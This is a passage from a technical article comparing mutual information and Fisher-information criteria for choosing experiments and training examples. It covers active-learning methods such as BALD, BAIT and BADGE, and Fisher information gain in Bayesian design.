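The logarithm of Fisher information also has diminishing returns. In the table, it lags mutual information by exactly one measurement because it leaves out the prior. With several parameters, whether Fisher information shows diminishing returns depends on how the investigator summarises the matrix. The log-determinant does, but the trace does not, because the trace of a sum of matrices is the sum of their traces.

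The rule for mutual information holds on average, but not after every result. For the coin that is two-headed with probability 0.05 and otherwise fair, the first toss gives an average of 0.033 nats. If it lands heads, the next toss will give an average of 0.061 nats, because it is now less certain which kind of coin it is. If it lands tails, the next toss will give no information. Averaged over the two results, the second toss gives 0.032 nats, slightly less than the first.

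The rule also fails without conditional independence. Suppose a scale has an unknown zero error. A reading with the pan empty gives no information about a parcel's weight by itself, but it corrects the zero error in a reading of the parcel. The parcel reading is therefore worth more after the empty-pan reading than alone, by either measure.

### Submodularity and the greedy algorithm

Mathematicians call a function of sets submodular if adding an item to a small set always raises the function at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. In symbols, for any $A\subseteq B$ and any $x$ outside $B$,

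$$f(A\cup\{x\})-f(A)\ \ge\ f(B\cup\{x\})-f(B).$$

The mutual information between the parameters and a set of conditionally independent observations is submodular, by the same argument about predictions. $\log\det(\mathrm{Id}+\Sigma F)$, where $\Sigma$ is the prior covariance, is also submodular because it is twice the mutual information of a linear model with normal noise.

This property makes it practical to choose a batch of observations. Ten observations can be chosen from a thousand candidates in about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways, far too many to compare. The greedy algorithm picks the single best candidate, then the candidate that adds most to it, and so on, which takes about ten thousand evaluations. George Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 that if the function is submodular, never falls when an item is added, and is zero for the empty set, the greedy batch achieves at least $1-1/e$,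 about 63%, of the best value possible for a batch of that size.

To prove this, suppose the best batch has $k$ members. Adding all of them to the current selection would close the gap to the best value. Because returns diminish, their separate gains sum to at least that gap, so at least one of them closes at least $1/k$ of it. The greedy choice gains at least as much, so each step leaves at most $1-1/k$ of the gap. After $k$ steps, the remaining gap is at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of the original, which is less than $1/e$.

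The greedy algorithm often does much better than 63%. Suppose two parcels have unknown weights, each with prior variance 1, and a scale can weigh either parcel alone with noise variance 0.25 or both together with noise variance 0.4. The first weighing gives 0.896 nats if both parcels are weighed together and 0.805 if one is weighed alone, so the greedy algorithm weighs them together first. It then weighs one alone, for a total of 1.498 nats. The best plan for two weighings is to weigh each parcel alone, which gives 1.609 nats, so the greedy algorithm reaches 93% of the best value.

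If the score is the trace of Fisher information, the greedy algorithm always finds the highest-scoring batch, because no candidate's score depends on what is already in the batch. For the same reason, it can repeatedly pick the same kind of observation, which is a problem in both designed experiments and machine learning.

### Choosing training examples for neural networks

Companies and laboratories often have plenty of unlabelled examples but little money for labels. A hospital, for example, may have a million scans but only a few hours of a radiologist's time. In active learning, engineers use a scoring rule to choose which examples to label, retrain the network on the enlarged training set, and repeat. Retraining a large network after every label would cost too much, so they usually request labels in batches.

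Houlsby and colleagues' 2011 method, Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), scores each example by the mutual information between its label and the network's parameters. To compute the score, it samples networks from the posterior and subtracts the average entropy of their separate predictions from the entropy of their average prediction. In 2017, Gal and colleagues adapted BALD to deep networks, which they sampled by switching off random units. They took the highest-scoring examples as the batch.

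Such a batch can be highly repetitive. If the pool contains ten near-identical pictures of an oddly written 7, all ten may have the highest scores, even though labeling one would resolve most of the uncertainty. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the joint mutual information of a batch is at most the sum of its examples' individual scores, so the highest-scoring examples may not form the most informative batch.

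BatchBALD, which Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal introduced in 2019, scores a batch by its joint mutual information and builds the batch greedily. The number of possible outcomes makes this score hard to compute. Ten images with ten possible labels each have ten billion label combinations, so larger batches require sampling. *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (2025) avoids these large joint probabilities by working with only two labels at a time.

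BADGE, also from 2019, is one of two other methods that work with the network's weights. For each example, it temporarily treats the network's most likely label as correct and calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights. A long gradient suggests that the network is uncertain. BADGE picks a batch of examples whose gradients are long and point in different directions. The original justification for this was intuitive and did not refer to information theory.

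Ash, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Gone Fishing*, introduced BAIT, which uses the Fisher information matrix of the last layer. If $\Lambda$ is the precision from the labels already collected plus a small constant, BAIT looks for the batch $S$ that minimises

$$\operatorname{tr}\Big[\Big(\Lambda+\sum_{i\in S}F_i\Big)^{-1}F_{\text{pool}}\Big],$$

where $F_{\text{pool}}$ is the Fisher information of the whole pool. In linear regression with a normal prior, this is proportional to the expected squared error of predictions across the pool. The inverse makes the objective sensitive to repetition, unlike the plain trace. But the objective isn't submodular, so the greedy guarantee does not apply. BAIT therefore adds twice as many examples as it needs, then removes the least useful half.

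### Kirsch and Gal's derivation

*Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) showed that all four methods approximate some kind of mutual information, although they look unrelated. The derivation first replaces the network's current posterior with a normal distribution. This is the Laplace approximation if the normal distribution is centred on the posterior's peak and has the curvature there as its precision. With precision matrix $\Lambda$, its entropy is $-\tfrac12\log\det\Lambda$ plus a constant.

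Labelling a batch adds the observed information $J_i$ of each new label to the precision. Subtracting the new entropy from the old one cancels the constant and gives

$$I\approx\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_y\log\det\Big(\mathrm{Id}+\Lambda^{-1}\sum_iJ_i\Big).$$

The expectation is over labels that nobody has seen yet. In some models the observed information is the same whatever the label, so it equals the Fisher information and the expectation disappears. A coin described by its log-odds is one example: the curvature is $\theta(1-\theta)$ for heads and for tails. The last layer of a standard classifier is another, if one treats the features that feed into it as fixed. This leaves

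$$I\approx\tfrac12\log\det\Big(\mathrm{Id}+\Lambda^{-1}\sum_iF_i\Big),$$

the formula for the linear model with the current posterior as the prior. For other networks, Kirsch and Gal have to assume that the average prediction is close to the prediction at a single parameter value. They concede that this is doubtful with little data, which is when active learning matters most. The log-determinant then becomes an approximate upper bound, because averaging matrices before taking the log-determinant can only raise the result.

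The last step uses the inequality $\log(1+\lambda)\le\lambda$ for each eigenvalue:

$$\tfrac12\log\det\Big(\mathrm{Id}+\Lambda^{-1}\sum_iF_i\Big)\ \le\ \tfrac12\sum_i\operatorname{tr}\big(\Lambda^{-1}F_i\big).$$

The right-hand side is a sum of separate scores, so it doesn't account for overlap between examples. This hardly matters when all the eigenvalues are small, because the two sides are then nearly equal, but when they are large, choosing a batch by its trace can give a poor one.

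Suppose a pool contains two almost identical video frames and one unrelated photograph. Each frame has Fisher information 4 about the same parameter, and the photograph has Fisher information 2 about a different one. Both parameters currently have variance 1.

| Batch | Half the trace | Sum of single mutual informations (nats) | Mutual information of the batch (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both frames | 4 | 1.609 | 1.099 |
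| One frame and the photograph | 3 | 1.354 | 1.354 |

The trace is higher for the two frames, although one frame and the photograph would give more information. Adding up the exact mutual information of each observation leads to the same mistake. A batch needs a joint score, whether it is calculated from predictions or from Fisher information.

Kirsch and Gal's results place the four methods as follows:

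| Method | Approximates the mutual information between | Calculated from |
|---|---|---|
| BALD | the parameters and one label | predictions |
| BatchBALD | the parameters and all the labels in the batch | predictions |
| BADGE | the parameters and all the labels in the batch, under a very wide prior | last-layer gradients |
| BAIT | the labels in the batch and the labels of other examples | last-layer Fisher information |

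Only BAIT targets predictions instead of parameters. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) derives both targets from one objective by changing what the investigator wants to know.

BADGE's approximation uses only the most likely label, so it undervalues examples on which the network is fairly confident. In a classifier with two labels and one weight, the squared gradient for the more likely label is proportional to $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is that label's probability, while the Fisher information is proportional to $p(1-p)$. The two agree at $p=0.5$, but at $p=0.9$ BADGE's value is only one ninth of the Fisher information.

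The framework also covers an older rule, expected gradient length, which scores an example by the average size of its gradient. One version squares the size before averaging, which makes the score equal to the trace of the example's Fisher information, so a batch of the highest-scoring examples can again contain many near-duplicates.

### How well do the approximations work?

Kirsch and Gal ran a small test on the MNIST handwritten digits. They trained a network on 80 images, reaching 83% accuracy, and scored 1,000 others. The BALD ranking had a correlation of 0.955 with the ranking by the log-determinant and 0.940 with the ranking by the trace. The values themselves were poor estimates. A label with ten possibilities can't give more than $\log10\approx2.3$ nats, but the scores based on Fisher information can exceed this limit.

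The high correlation for the trace is less reassuring than it looks. Kirsch and Gal scored images one at a time, so their comparison could not reveal problems caused by near-duplicates. They also didn't retrain the network on the selected images, and they called the comparison preliminary.

BAIT has been tested much more extensively. Ash and colleagues tried it on five pairings of data set and network, using handwritten digits, house numbers, small photographs and a table of data. For each pairing they used batches of 10, 100 and 1,000 examples and five random starts, beginning with 100 labelled examples. They compared BAIT with BADGE, random selection, a method that picks the least confident predictions, and Core-Set, which picks examples spread widely across the network's internal representation. They counted one method as better than another when the difference in accuracy was significant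 at the 5% level. BAIT had the best overall record, and it matched or beat the best competitor in the learning curves they show in detail. It takes longer than BADGE to pick each example, by a factor roughly equal to the number of possible labels. The comparison didn't include BALD or BatchBALD, so it doesn't show whether it is better to choose examples using Fisher information or predictions.

Ash and colleagues also compared BAIT's objective with the determinant of Fisher information. On MNIST images reduced to 128 numbers each, with 50 batches of ten, BAIT's objective gave higher accuracy. The advantage was larger when the reduction was random than when a network had learned it.

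An artificial regression problem with 100 parameters helps explain the advantage. In one version, each input involved only one parameter, and the $i$th parameter appeared with probability proportional to $1/i^2$. The determinant rule cycled through the parameters and gave rare ones as many labels as common ones. BAIT concentrated on the common ones and had a much lower error. If the prior is negligible and labels are plentiful, the error is smallest when the number of labels for the $i$th parameter is proportional to $1/i$, so the most common parameter should get 100 times as many labels as the rarest. In another version, with inputs drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance, the two rules performed almost identically.

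Kirsch and Gal point out that this comparison changes the target as well as replacing a determinant with a trace. In the determinant that Ash and colleagues used, the term for the pool cancels out, leaving a rule for learning the parameters, whereas BAIT is a rule for making good predictions on the pool. BAIT's advantage could come entirely from the change of target rather than from the trace.

### Predictions or gradients?

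Kirsch (2023), in *Black-Box Batch Active Learning for Regression*, kept the selection rules fixed and changed only how they measure the similarity of two examples. The gradient versions used the network's derivatives, which amounts to approximating Fisher information. The prediction versions used ten trained networks and measured how their predictions for the two examples varied together. Across 15 regression data sets, the prediction versions had slightly lower average error for most rules, including BALD, BatchBALD and BADGE. BAIT was one of two exceptions. With the largest batches, of 4,096 examples, the gradient versions did about as well as the prediction versions.

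Kirsch suggests that the gradient versions perform worse when data are scarce because a single normal distribution then fits the posterior badly. Ten separately trained networks can end up near different peaks of the posterior, and their disagreement reflects the distance between those peaks. Fisher information had the same weakness in the sine wave example, though Kirsch offers this explanation as a hypothesis and didn't measure the posteriors.

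Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026), in *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning*, made the comparison for outputs whose distribution can have several peaks. Each network in their ensemble predicts a mixture of normal distributions. The entropy of such a mixture has no exact formula, so they subtract an upper bound on each network's entropy from a lower bound on the entropy of the combined prediction. The result never exceeds the ensemble's true mutual information.

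In one benchmark, five linked particles each sit in one of two valleys, and random kicks may push them across. The network has to predict their positions at four later times. Another benchmark imitates a material whose phase depends on its composition. The table gives the final test loss, where lower is better:

| Selection rule | Particles, 1,100 labels | Material phases, 550 labels |
|---|---|---|
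| Mutual information lower bound | 71 | 1.99 |
| Variance of the ensemble's predictions | 122 | 2.06 |
| BAIT | 281 | 2.19 |
| Core-Set | 304 | 1.99 |
| Random | 518 | 2.21 |

Two networks can predict the same average position for a particle but differ on which valley it is in. Mutual information reflects this difference, but the variance of the average predictions does not. In a third benchmark, the mutual information rule and Core-Set were nearly tied, and both did better than BAIT.

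These results are the clearest recent evidence for calculating mutual information from predictions, but they probably overstate BAIT's weakness. Guilhoto and colleagues gave BAIT a Fisher information estimate based on a single random sample, and they blame the noise in that estimate for BAIT's poor result on the material phases. They also designed all three synthetic benchmarks to have outputs with several peaks. In their main comparison, they took the highest-scoring examples without checking for overlap. On the material phases, adding a rule that spreads out the batch lowered the loss from 1.99 to 1.95, a difference within the variation between runs.

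### Removing the uncertainty that no data can remove

Mutual information is predictive entropy minus the noise in the observations. Researchers call this noise aleatoric uncertainty and the remainder, which more data can remove, epistemic uncertainty. It is hard to check whether a method has separated the two on real photographs, because nobody knows the true probability of each label.

Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, avoided this problem by using generated images. They trained a generative model for each class of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, at a resolution of 64 by 64 pixels. Each model can produce new images and calculate exactly how probable any image is, so Bayes' rule gives the true probability of each label for every generated image.

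They compared random selection, selection by predictive entropy, and selection by the exact Kullback–Leibler divergence of the network's prediction from the true label probabilities (the exact epistemic score). With the same number of labels, the exact epistemic score gave a 1.6 times larger gain in accuracy than entropy. In the middle of the run, it needed 47.8% fewer labels than entropy to reach the same accuracy. The irreducible entropy in this world averaged about 0.10 nats per image, so a modest amount of ambiguity was apparently enough to make selection by entropy less effective.

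The exact score measures how wrong the network currently is, which a learner can calculate only in an artificial world. Mutual information instead measures how much the learner expects to learn from a label. The experiment supports subtracting the irreducible part, but it doesn't compare mutual information with Fisher information or show how much of the gain would remain if an ensemble had to estimate the epistemic part.

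### Fine-tuning data for language models

Developers who adapt a language model to follow instructions face the same problem of choosing a batch. Many of them also train a reward model, which learns from people's choices between two responses and predicts which one people would prefer. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, asked which pairs of responses are worth showing to people. In the usual model, the probability $p$ that a person prefers the first response depends on the difference between the two rewards. If $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are the features that the reward model's last layer receives, the Fisher information about that layer's weights is

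$$F=\sum_{\text{pairs}}p(1-p)\,(\phi_1-\phi_2)(\phi_1-\phi_2)^\top.$$

A good pair therefore has responses with very different features but similar rewards. A pair with $p=0.5$ carries about 25 times as much information as one with the same features and $p=0.99$. Shen and colleagues compare the second pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, from which we learn little about either player.

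The paper tests eight selection rules, including BatchBALD, on two data sets and three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two versions of D-optimality, applied to the last layer, gave the best and most stable results. One uses only the new batch, and the other adds the Fisher information of the pairs already labelled. The paper notes that this addition makes the log-determinant an approximation to the mutual information of the batch. In this comparison, a Fisher-based approximation therefore did better than a prediction-based one, the opposite of the particle benchmark's result. The last layer of a reward model is close to logistic regression, where the normal approximation is more likely to be accurate than it is for outputs with several peaks.

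Fine-tuning examples usually come with their responses already written, so the developer chooses which examples to train on rather than which to label. Under Kirsch and Gal's approximation, this makes little difference for a last layer, because the observed information there doesn't depend on the label. *FisherSFT* (2025) selects examples by the log-determinant of their Fisher information, summed over every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response.

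Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a similar objective in *SPICE*, $\log\det(\mathrm{Id}+\alpha F_S)$, where $\alpha>0$ is a constant and $F_S$ comes from the gradients of the actual responses in the set $S$. They found that the gain from another example fell to half its initial value within 10 to 30 selections. To explain why returns diminish faster for some sets than for others, they give a sharper version of the greedy guarantee. Let $c$ be the largest fraction of its initial gain that any example can lose once all the others are in the set. The greedy algorithm then achieves at least $(1-e^{-c})/c$ of the best value, which is 63% when $c=1$ and 79% when $c=0.5$.

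The method also subtracts a penalty when an example's gradient points against the average gradient of those already chosen. With 10% of the training data, it matched or exceeded six alternatives, including training on all the data, across eight benchmarks with two 7-billion-parameter models. The sets it selected had higher log-determinants than those selected by the original criteria.

The penalty does not itself correct for repeated information. Reversing a gradient does not change its contribution to $F_S$, so two examples have the same log-determinant whether their gradients point in the same direction or in opposite directions. Chang and colleagues derive a bound on the loss of information that uses squared products of gradients, which also do not depend on the gradients' signs. They found that examples with more conflict tended to add less information, with a rank correlation of −0.79,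 but part of the method's success may come from smoother training.

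## Can the trace of the Fisher information guide a Bayesian experiment?

The trace of the Fisher information counts every repeat of an observation in full, so it is a poor way to choose a batch of training examples. But there is also a serious Bayesian argument for using it. Walker (2016), in *Bayesian information in an experiment and the Fisher information distance*, proposed judging an experiment by a quantity now known as Fisher information gain. The expected value of this gain is the prior average of the trace, and this result doesn't require a large-sample approximation.

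### Walker's proposal

Walker connected two quantities that share a name. One is the Fisher information of a model about its parameters. The other belongs to a single density and measures how steeply its logarithm slopes on average:

$$P=\int\|\nabla\log p(\theta)\|^2\,p(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

Here $\nabla$ stands for the list of derivatives with respect to the parameters, and $\|\cdot\|^2$ for the sum of their squares. For one parameter, $P$ is the prior term in Efroimovich's inequality. A normal density with variance $V$ has $P=1/V$, so $P$ is large when the density is narrow and its sides are steep.

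An experiment should replace the prior with a steeper posterior. Overstall (2020), in *Properties of Fisher information gain for Bayesian design of experiments*, gives Walker's measure of the gain as

$$\|\nabla\log p(\theta\mid y)\|^2-\|\nabla\log p(\theta)\|^2.$$

Bayes' rule makes the average easy to find. The log-posterior is the log-prior plus the log-likelihood minus $\log p(y)$, and the last term does not depend on $\theta$, so its gradient is zero. Substituting the other two gradients gives

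$$\|\nabla\log p(y\mid\theta)\|^2+2\,\nabla\log p(\theta)\cdot\nabla\log p(y\mid\theta).$$

The gradient of the log-likelihood averages to zero at the true parameter value, so the cross term disappears on average. The average square of the gradient is the Fisher information, summed over the parameters:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gain}]=\mathbb{E}_\theta\operatorname{tr}F(\theta).$$

For one measurement with normal noise, the prior has steepness $1/v$ and the posterior $1/v+1/s$, and the difference is the Fisher information, $1/s$.

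### Two ways to score a report

In 1979, Bernardo argued for mutual information by rating an investigator's reported distribution with a logarithmic score. Prangle, Harbisher and Gillespie showed in *Bayesian experimental design without posterior calculations* (2019) that the same argument with a different score leads to the trace of the Fisher information.

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a reported density $q$ once the true value $\theta$ is known. It is strictly proper if reporting one's actual beliefs, and nothing else, minimises the expected penalty. The logarithmic score is

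$$S_{\log}(q,\theta)=-\log q(\theta),$$

and the Hyvärinen score is

$$S_{H}(q,\theta)=2\,\Delta\log q(\theta)+\|\nabla\log q(\theta)\|^2,$$

where $\Delta$ is the sum of the second derivatives. According to a blog post by Prangle, in *High dimensional Bayesian experimental design*, the logarithmic score is essentially the only strictly proper rule that depends on nothing except the density reported at the true value. The Hyvärinen score also uses the slope and curvature there.

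The argument then has four steps. The investigator picks a design. Nature draws the parameters from the prior and the data from the likelihood. The investigator sees the data and reports a density, and the best report under any strictly proper rule is the posterior. Finally, the investigator compares the expected penalty with what it would have been for reporting the prior. Under the logarithmic score, the expected improvement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, and averaging over the data gives mutual information. Under the Hyvärinen score it is the average of

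$$\|\nabla\log p(\theta\mid y)-\nabla\log p(\theta)\|^2=\|\nabla\log p(y\mid\theta)\|^2,$$

and averaging over the data gives the expected trace. Prangle and colleagues use the name Fisher information gain for this last expression. It differs from Walker's in individual cases but has the same average.

This matters for a dispute about what counts as Bayesian. Prangle and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Ryan and colleagues, which reserved "fully Bayesian" for measures that are functions of the posterior and called summaries of the Fisher information matrix "pseudo-Bayesian". The trace looks pseudo-Bayesian, since nobody needs a posterior to calculate it, but it ranks designs exactly as a divergence between posterior and prior does. Overstall contrasts it with the usual Bayesian versions of D-optimality and A-optimality, which approximate mutual information and expected squared error in large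 samples. The trace is exact for its own purpose, provided that the parameters are continuous and the densities are smooth and fade away gradually. (A flat prior on an interval fails this condition at its edges.)

The trace is therefore a respectable criterion, but it may not reward the right thing. If the investigator's beliefs are normal with variance $W$, the best expected logarithmic penalty is $\tfrac12\log(2\pi eW)$, and the best expected Hyvärinen penalty is $-1/W$. The logarithmic penalty falls linearly with the logarithm of the precision $1/W$, while the Hyvärinen penalty falls linearly with the precision itself. Measuring the steel rod therefore improves the Hyvärinen score by 4, and measuring the plank improves it by only 0.04.

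Rewarding precision itself also favours risky experiments. Suppose a parameter has prior variance 1. An unreliable sensor gives a reading only one time in ten, with noise variance 1/1000, and a reliable one always gives a reading, with noise variance 1/50. The unreliable sensor has higher Fisher information (100 versus 50) but lower mutual information (0.35 versus 1.97 nats). Prangle speculated in the post that the trace might be "too risk seeking" in this way.

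The slopes of a posterior's log-density are also a poor guide to how much probability each peak holds. If two peaks are far apart, doubling the weight of one hardly changes the slope near either. The Hyvärinen score therefore does not penalize a posterior for having many peaks, which is why the average Fisher information of the sine wave could grow without limit.

### Units

Suppose an investigator describes the same model with new parameters $\phi$ instead of $\theta$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the log-likelihood picks up a factor for each derivative of the old parameters with respect to the new, and

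$$F_\phi=J^\top F_\theta J,\qquad J_{ij}=\frac{\partial\theta_i}{\partial\phi_j}.$$

Switching a length from millimetres to centimetres multiplies the Fisher information about it by 100. A nonlinear change of parameter can also reverse which of two observations has more Fisher information. If a count has a Poisson distribution with mean $\theta$, its Fisher information is $1/\theta$ about the mean and $\theta$ about the logarithm of the mean. A count with mean 4 therefore has more information about its mean than a count with mean 100 does (0.25 against 0.01), but less about the logarithm of its mean (4 against 100).

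Mutual information averages the logarithm of the ratio of posterior to prior density. A change of parameters multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. Summaries of the Fisher information matrix fall somewhere in between:

| Summary | After a change of units or other linear change | After a curved change, such as taking logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Prior average of the trace | ranking can change | ranking can change |
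| Trace of the average matrix, weighted by the prior covariance | same value | ranking can change |
| Determinant of the average matrix | same ranking | ranking can change |
| Prior average of the log-determinant | same ranking | same ranking |
| Mutual information | same value | same value |

The determinant handles a change of parameters well because the change multiplies it by $(\det J)^2$, whatever the design. This factor is constant if the change is linear. If the change is nonlinear, the factor varies with $\theta$ and can alter how designs rank by their average determinant. Averaging the log determinant avoids this, because the factor becomes an added term that is the same for every design.

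Changing the units of a model's only parameter multiplies every trace by the same number, so the ranking of experiments stays the same. But when a model has several parameters, changing the units of one changes its weight relative to the others. The trace adds the precisions together, so it counts one unit of precision about a rate per hour the same as one unit of precision about a volume in litres, and no investigator has a reason to want that particular weighting.

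### Every observation at one point

Because Fisher information adds across independent observations, so does its trace. Overstall worked out the consequence for a broad class of models, the exponential family, which includes normal, Poisson, binomial and gamma responses. The expected trace of a design with settings $d_1,\dots,d_n$ is, up to constants that don't depend on the design, a sum $\varphi(d_1)+\dots+\varphi(d_n)$ with

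$$\varphi(d)=\sum_j\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\frac{1}{\operatorname{Var}(y\mid\theta,d)}\left(\frac{\partial\mu(\theta,d)}{\partial\theta_j}\right)^2\right],$$

where $\mu(\theta,d)$ is the expected response at setting $d$. No observation's contribution depends on where the others are. The investigator need only find the single setting that maximises $\varphi$ and repeat it $n$ times, and this is always an optimal design. The result also holds for normal responses whose noise variance is an unknown nuisance parameter with an inverse-gamma prior.

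Overstall's result reduces a search over twenty runs with four controls each from 80 dimensions to four. But if $\varphi$ has only one maximum, every optimal design puts all its observations there. If $\varphi$ has fewer maxima than the model has parameters, no optimal design can determine all the parameters, however many observations it includes, because some combination of them can change without changing the distribution of the data. A Bayesian analysis still produces a posterior, but the conditional posterior of some parameters given the others is identical to their conditional prior.

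Overstall's response-surface example has two controls, each between −1 and 1, and six parameters: an intercept, a slope and a squared term for each control, and an interaction. Here $\varphi$ is largest at the four corners of the square, so an optimal design has at most four distinct settings for six parameters. At every corner both squared terms equal 1, as does the intercept's term, so the data depend on those three parameters only through their sum. Separating them requires some observations away from the corners.

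The same thing can happen even when a design has at least as many distinct settings as the model has parameters. Suppose a model has two parameters, an intercept and the coefficient of a squared term, and one control between −1 and 1. A design can use both −1 and 1, but the expected response is the same at both settings. Overstall proves that an intercept and any squared term always cause this problem for trace-optimal designs in normal linear models of this type.

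His logistic example comes from a standard test problem with four controls, five parameters and a yes-or-no response. He searched numerically from 1,000 random starting points and found only two maxima, at $(-0.87,1,1,1)$ and its mirror image. Any trace-optimal design therefore has at most two distinct settings for five parameters.

In the drug example, an experimenter chooses when to measure a drug's concentration in an organism during the 24 hours after the drug enters. The concentration rises at one unknown rate and decays at another. The function $\varphi$ has a single maximum at the end of the period, so the experimenter takes every sample at 24 hours. By then the term involving the rate of rise has shrunk to less than a thousandth of its initial size, even at the slowest rate the prior allows, so the samples provide practically no information about the rate of rise.

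Under a narrow prior, mutual information also behaves like a trace and can favour repeating one measurement, but only until the repeats have sufficiently reduced the uncertainty in that direction, whereas the trace of the Fisher information keeps favouring the same measurement however often it is repeated.

### Dividing time between two Poisson rates

Prangle and colleagues use a small example to compare the measures. An experimenter has one unit of time to divide between counting events from two sources with unknown rates $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The detector for source 1 is twice as sensitive as the one for source 2, and $\tau$ is the share of time spent on source 1. The counts are Poisson with means $2\tau\theta_1$ and $(1-\tau)\theta_2$. Both rates have the prior density $\theta e^{-\theta}$, whose mean is 2.

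The Fisher information matrix is diagonal, with entries $2\tau/\theta_1$ and $(1-\tau)/\theta_2$. Under this prior the average of $1/\theta$ is 1, so the expected matrix has entries $2\tau$ and $1-\tau$. Its trace is $1+\tau$ and its determinant is $2\tau(1-\tau)$.

| Share of time on source 1 | Expected trace | Determinant of the expected matrix | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.324 |
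| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.512 |
| 0.77 | 1.77 | 0.35 | 0.534 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.518 |

Maximizing the trace assigns all the time to source 1 and leaves the posterior for source 2 equal to the prior. The choice also depends on the units. If the experimenter expresses $\theta_2$ in a unit twice as large, its Fisher information quadruples, the trace becomes $2\tau+4(1-\tau)$, and all the time moves to source 2. With a unit about 1.41 times as large, every division of the time gives the same trace.

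Prangle and colleagues say that maximizing mutual information splits the time equally, as maximizing the determinant does, but the table shows that this isn't quite right. Their proof starts by rescaling the rates so that the two detectors are equally sensitive. Rescaling doesn't change the mutual information, but the proof wrongly treats the rescaled rates as if they still had the same prior. An equal split does maximize mutual information when the detectors are equally sensitive. If both have the lower sensitivity, it gives 0.377 nats, against 0.324 for watching one source all the time, while the trace is the same for both plans. With the unequal detectors, the best plan spends about 77% of the time on source 1, and an equal split is slightly worse than ignoring source 2.

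One unit of time yields only a few counts, so the prior still matters a good deal. In a longer experiment, the mutual information about each rate grows with the logarithm of the time spent measuring it, and the best division of time approaches an equal split. Maximizing the trace would put all the time on source 1 however long the experiment lasted.

### Fifteen samples in 24 hours

The main test by Prangle and colleagues is a simulated drug study with three unknowns, different from Overstall's. After a dose of 400 units, the concentration at time $t$ is

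$$x(t)=\frac{400\,\theta_2}{\theta_3(\theta_2-\theta_1)}\left(e^{-\theta_1t}-e^{-\theta_2t}\right).$$

Here $\theta_1$ is the rate at which the body eliminates the drug, $\theta_2$ is the rate at which the body absorbs it, and $\theta_3$ is the volume through which the drug spreads. Their prior medians are 0.1 per hour, 1 per hour and 20 units of volume, respectively, each with an uncertainty of roughly 22%. Each measurement has normal noise with variance 0.1. The task is to choose 15 sampling times within 24 hours, with repeats allowed.

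| Objective | Sampling times chosen (hours) | Runs | Mean time per design (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected trace | all 15 near 12 | 100 | 1.4 |
| Determinant of the expected matrix | clusters near 1.1, 3.4 and 14.0 | 100 | 1.4 |
| Mutual information, by prior contrastive estimation | looser clusters near 1, 4 and 14 | 100 | 36 |
| Mutual information, by approximate coordinate exchange | spread across the whole period | 30 | 8,012 |

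Maximizing the trace put all 15 samples at a single time in all 100 runs. The parameters' units largely explain which time. At the prior medians, the elimination rate contributes more than 99.9% of the trace for a sample taken at 12 hours, largely because the rate is a small number when expressed per hour, so a change of one unit would be enormous. If we describe all three parameters by their logarithms, so that changes in them are measured proportionally, the best single time at the medians moves from about 11 hours to about 2.25 hours. Maximizing the trace would still put all 15 samples at that one time.

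Prangle and colleagues then simulated data for one set of true values, an elimination rate of 0.14 and a volume of 12.29, using the same random noise for both Fisher-based designs. The posterior was a long, thin ridge when every sample was taken near 12 hours. Fast elimination with a small volume can produce the same concentration as slow elimination with a large volume, and repeating the measurement does not help to distinguish the two. The posterior determined one combination of the parameters very precisely, but each parameter remained almost as uncertain as before. When the samples were taken in the three clusters chosen by the determinant, the posterior was concentrated around the true values of both parameters.

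Neither method for mutual information had converged, so 36 and 8,012 seconds are lower bounds on the time they need. Prangle and colleagues report in an earlier version of the paper that the clusters were still tightening during a second hour of prior contrastive estimation. The times are also averages per design, and the first three methods ran 100 searches in parallel, whereas approximate coordinate exchange ran its searches one after another. For the parallel methods, an average of 36 seconds means an hour's wait for the whole set, and 1.4 seconds means a little over two minutes. Prangle and colleagues claim only that their approach is at least ten times faster, which seems fair.

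Prangle and colleagues estimated the mutual information of each final design and found a higher average for those chosen by the determinant than for those from either method for maximising mutual information. They take this as further evidence that the slower methods hadn't finished optimising. For this model, then, an investigator who wanted high mutual information and had only a few minutes would have done better to maximise the determinant.

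Different runs of the fast search for the determinant found the same three sampling times but divided the 15 samples among them differently. To correct this, a second stage moves samples between clusters as long as the objective improves. With this stage, the average running time was 2.2 seconds, and the search found a design with seven samples in the earliest cluster, where none of the 100 original runs had put more than six. In a more realistic version that required at least 15 minutes between samples, the clusters stayed in the same places but spread out.

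### An adversary who chooses the parameters

The determinant in these comparisons comes from a fix to the scoring argument. Because the trace depends on the choice of parameters, Prangle and colleagues let an adversary make that choice. The experimenter picks a design, and the adversary then picks an invertible matrix $A$ and replaces the parameters with $\phi=A^{-1}\theta$. The experimenter sees the data and reports a density for $\phi$, and the adversary wants that report to score as badly as possible.

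Write $\bar F$ for the prior average of the Fisher information matrix. After the adversary's move, the expected trace is $\operatorname{tr}(A^\top\bar FA)$. The rules require $\det A=1$, since otherwise the adversary could shrink every design's reward towards zero by changing all the units together. With that restriction, the eigenvalues of $A^\top\bar FA$ always multiply to $\det\bar F$, and for a fixed product a sum is smallest when all its terms are equal. With $d$ parameters, the adversary can therefore reduce the trace to

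$$d\,(\det\bar F)^{1/d}$$

and no further. An experimenter who expects this will choose the design with the largest $\det\bar F$.

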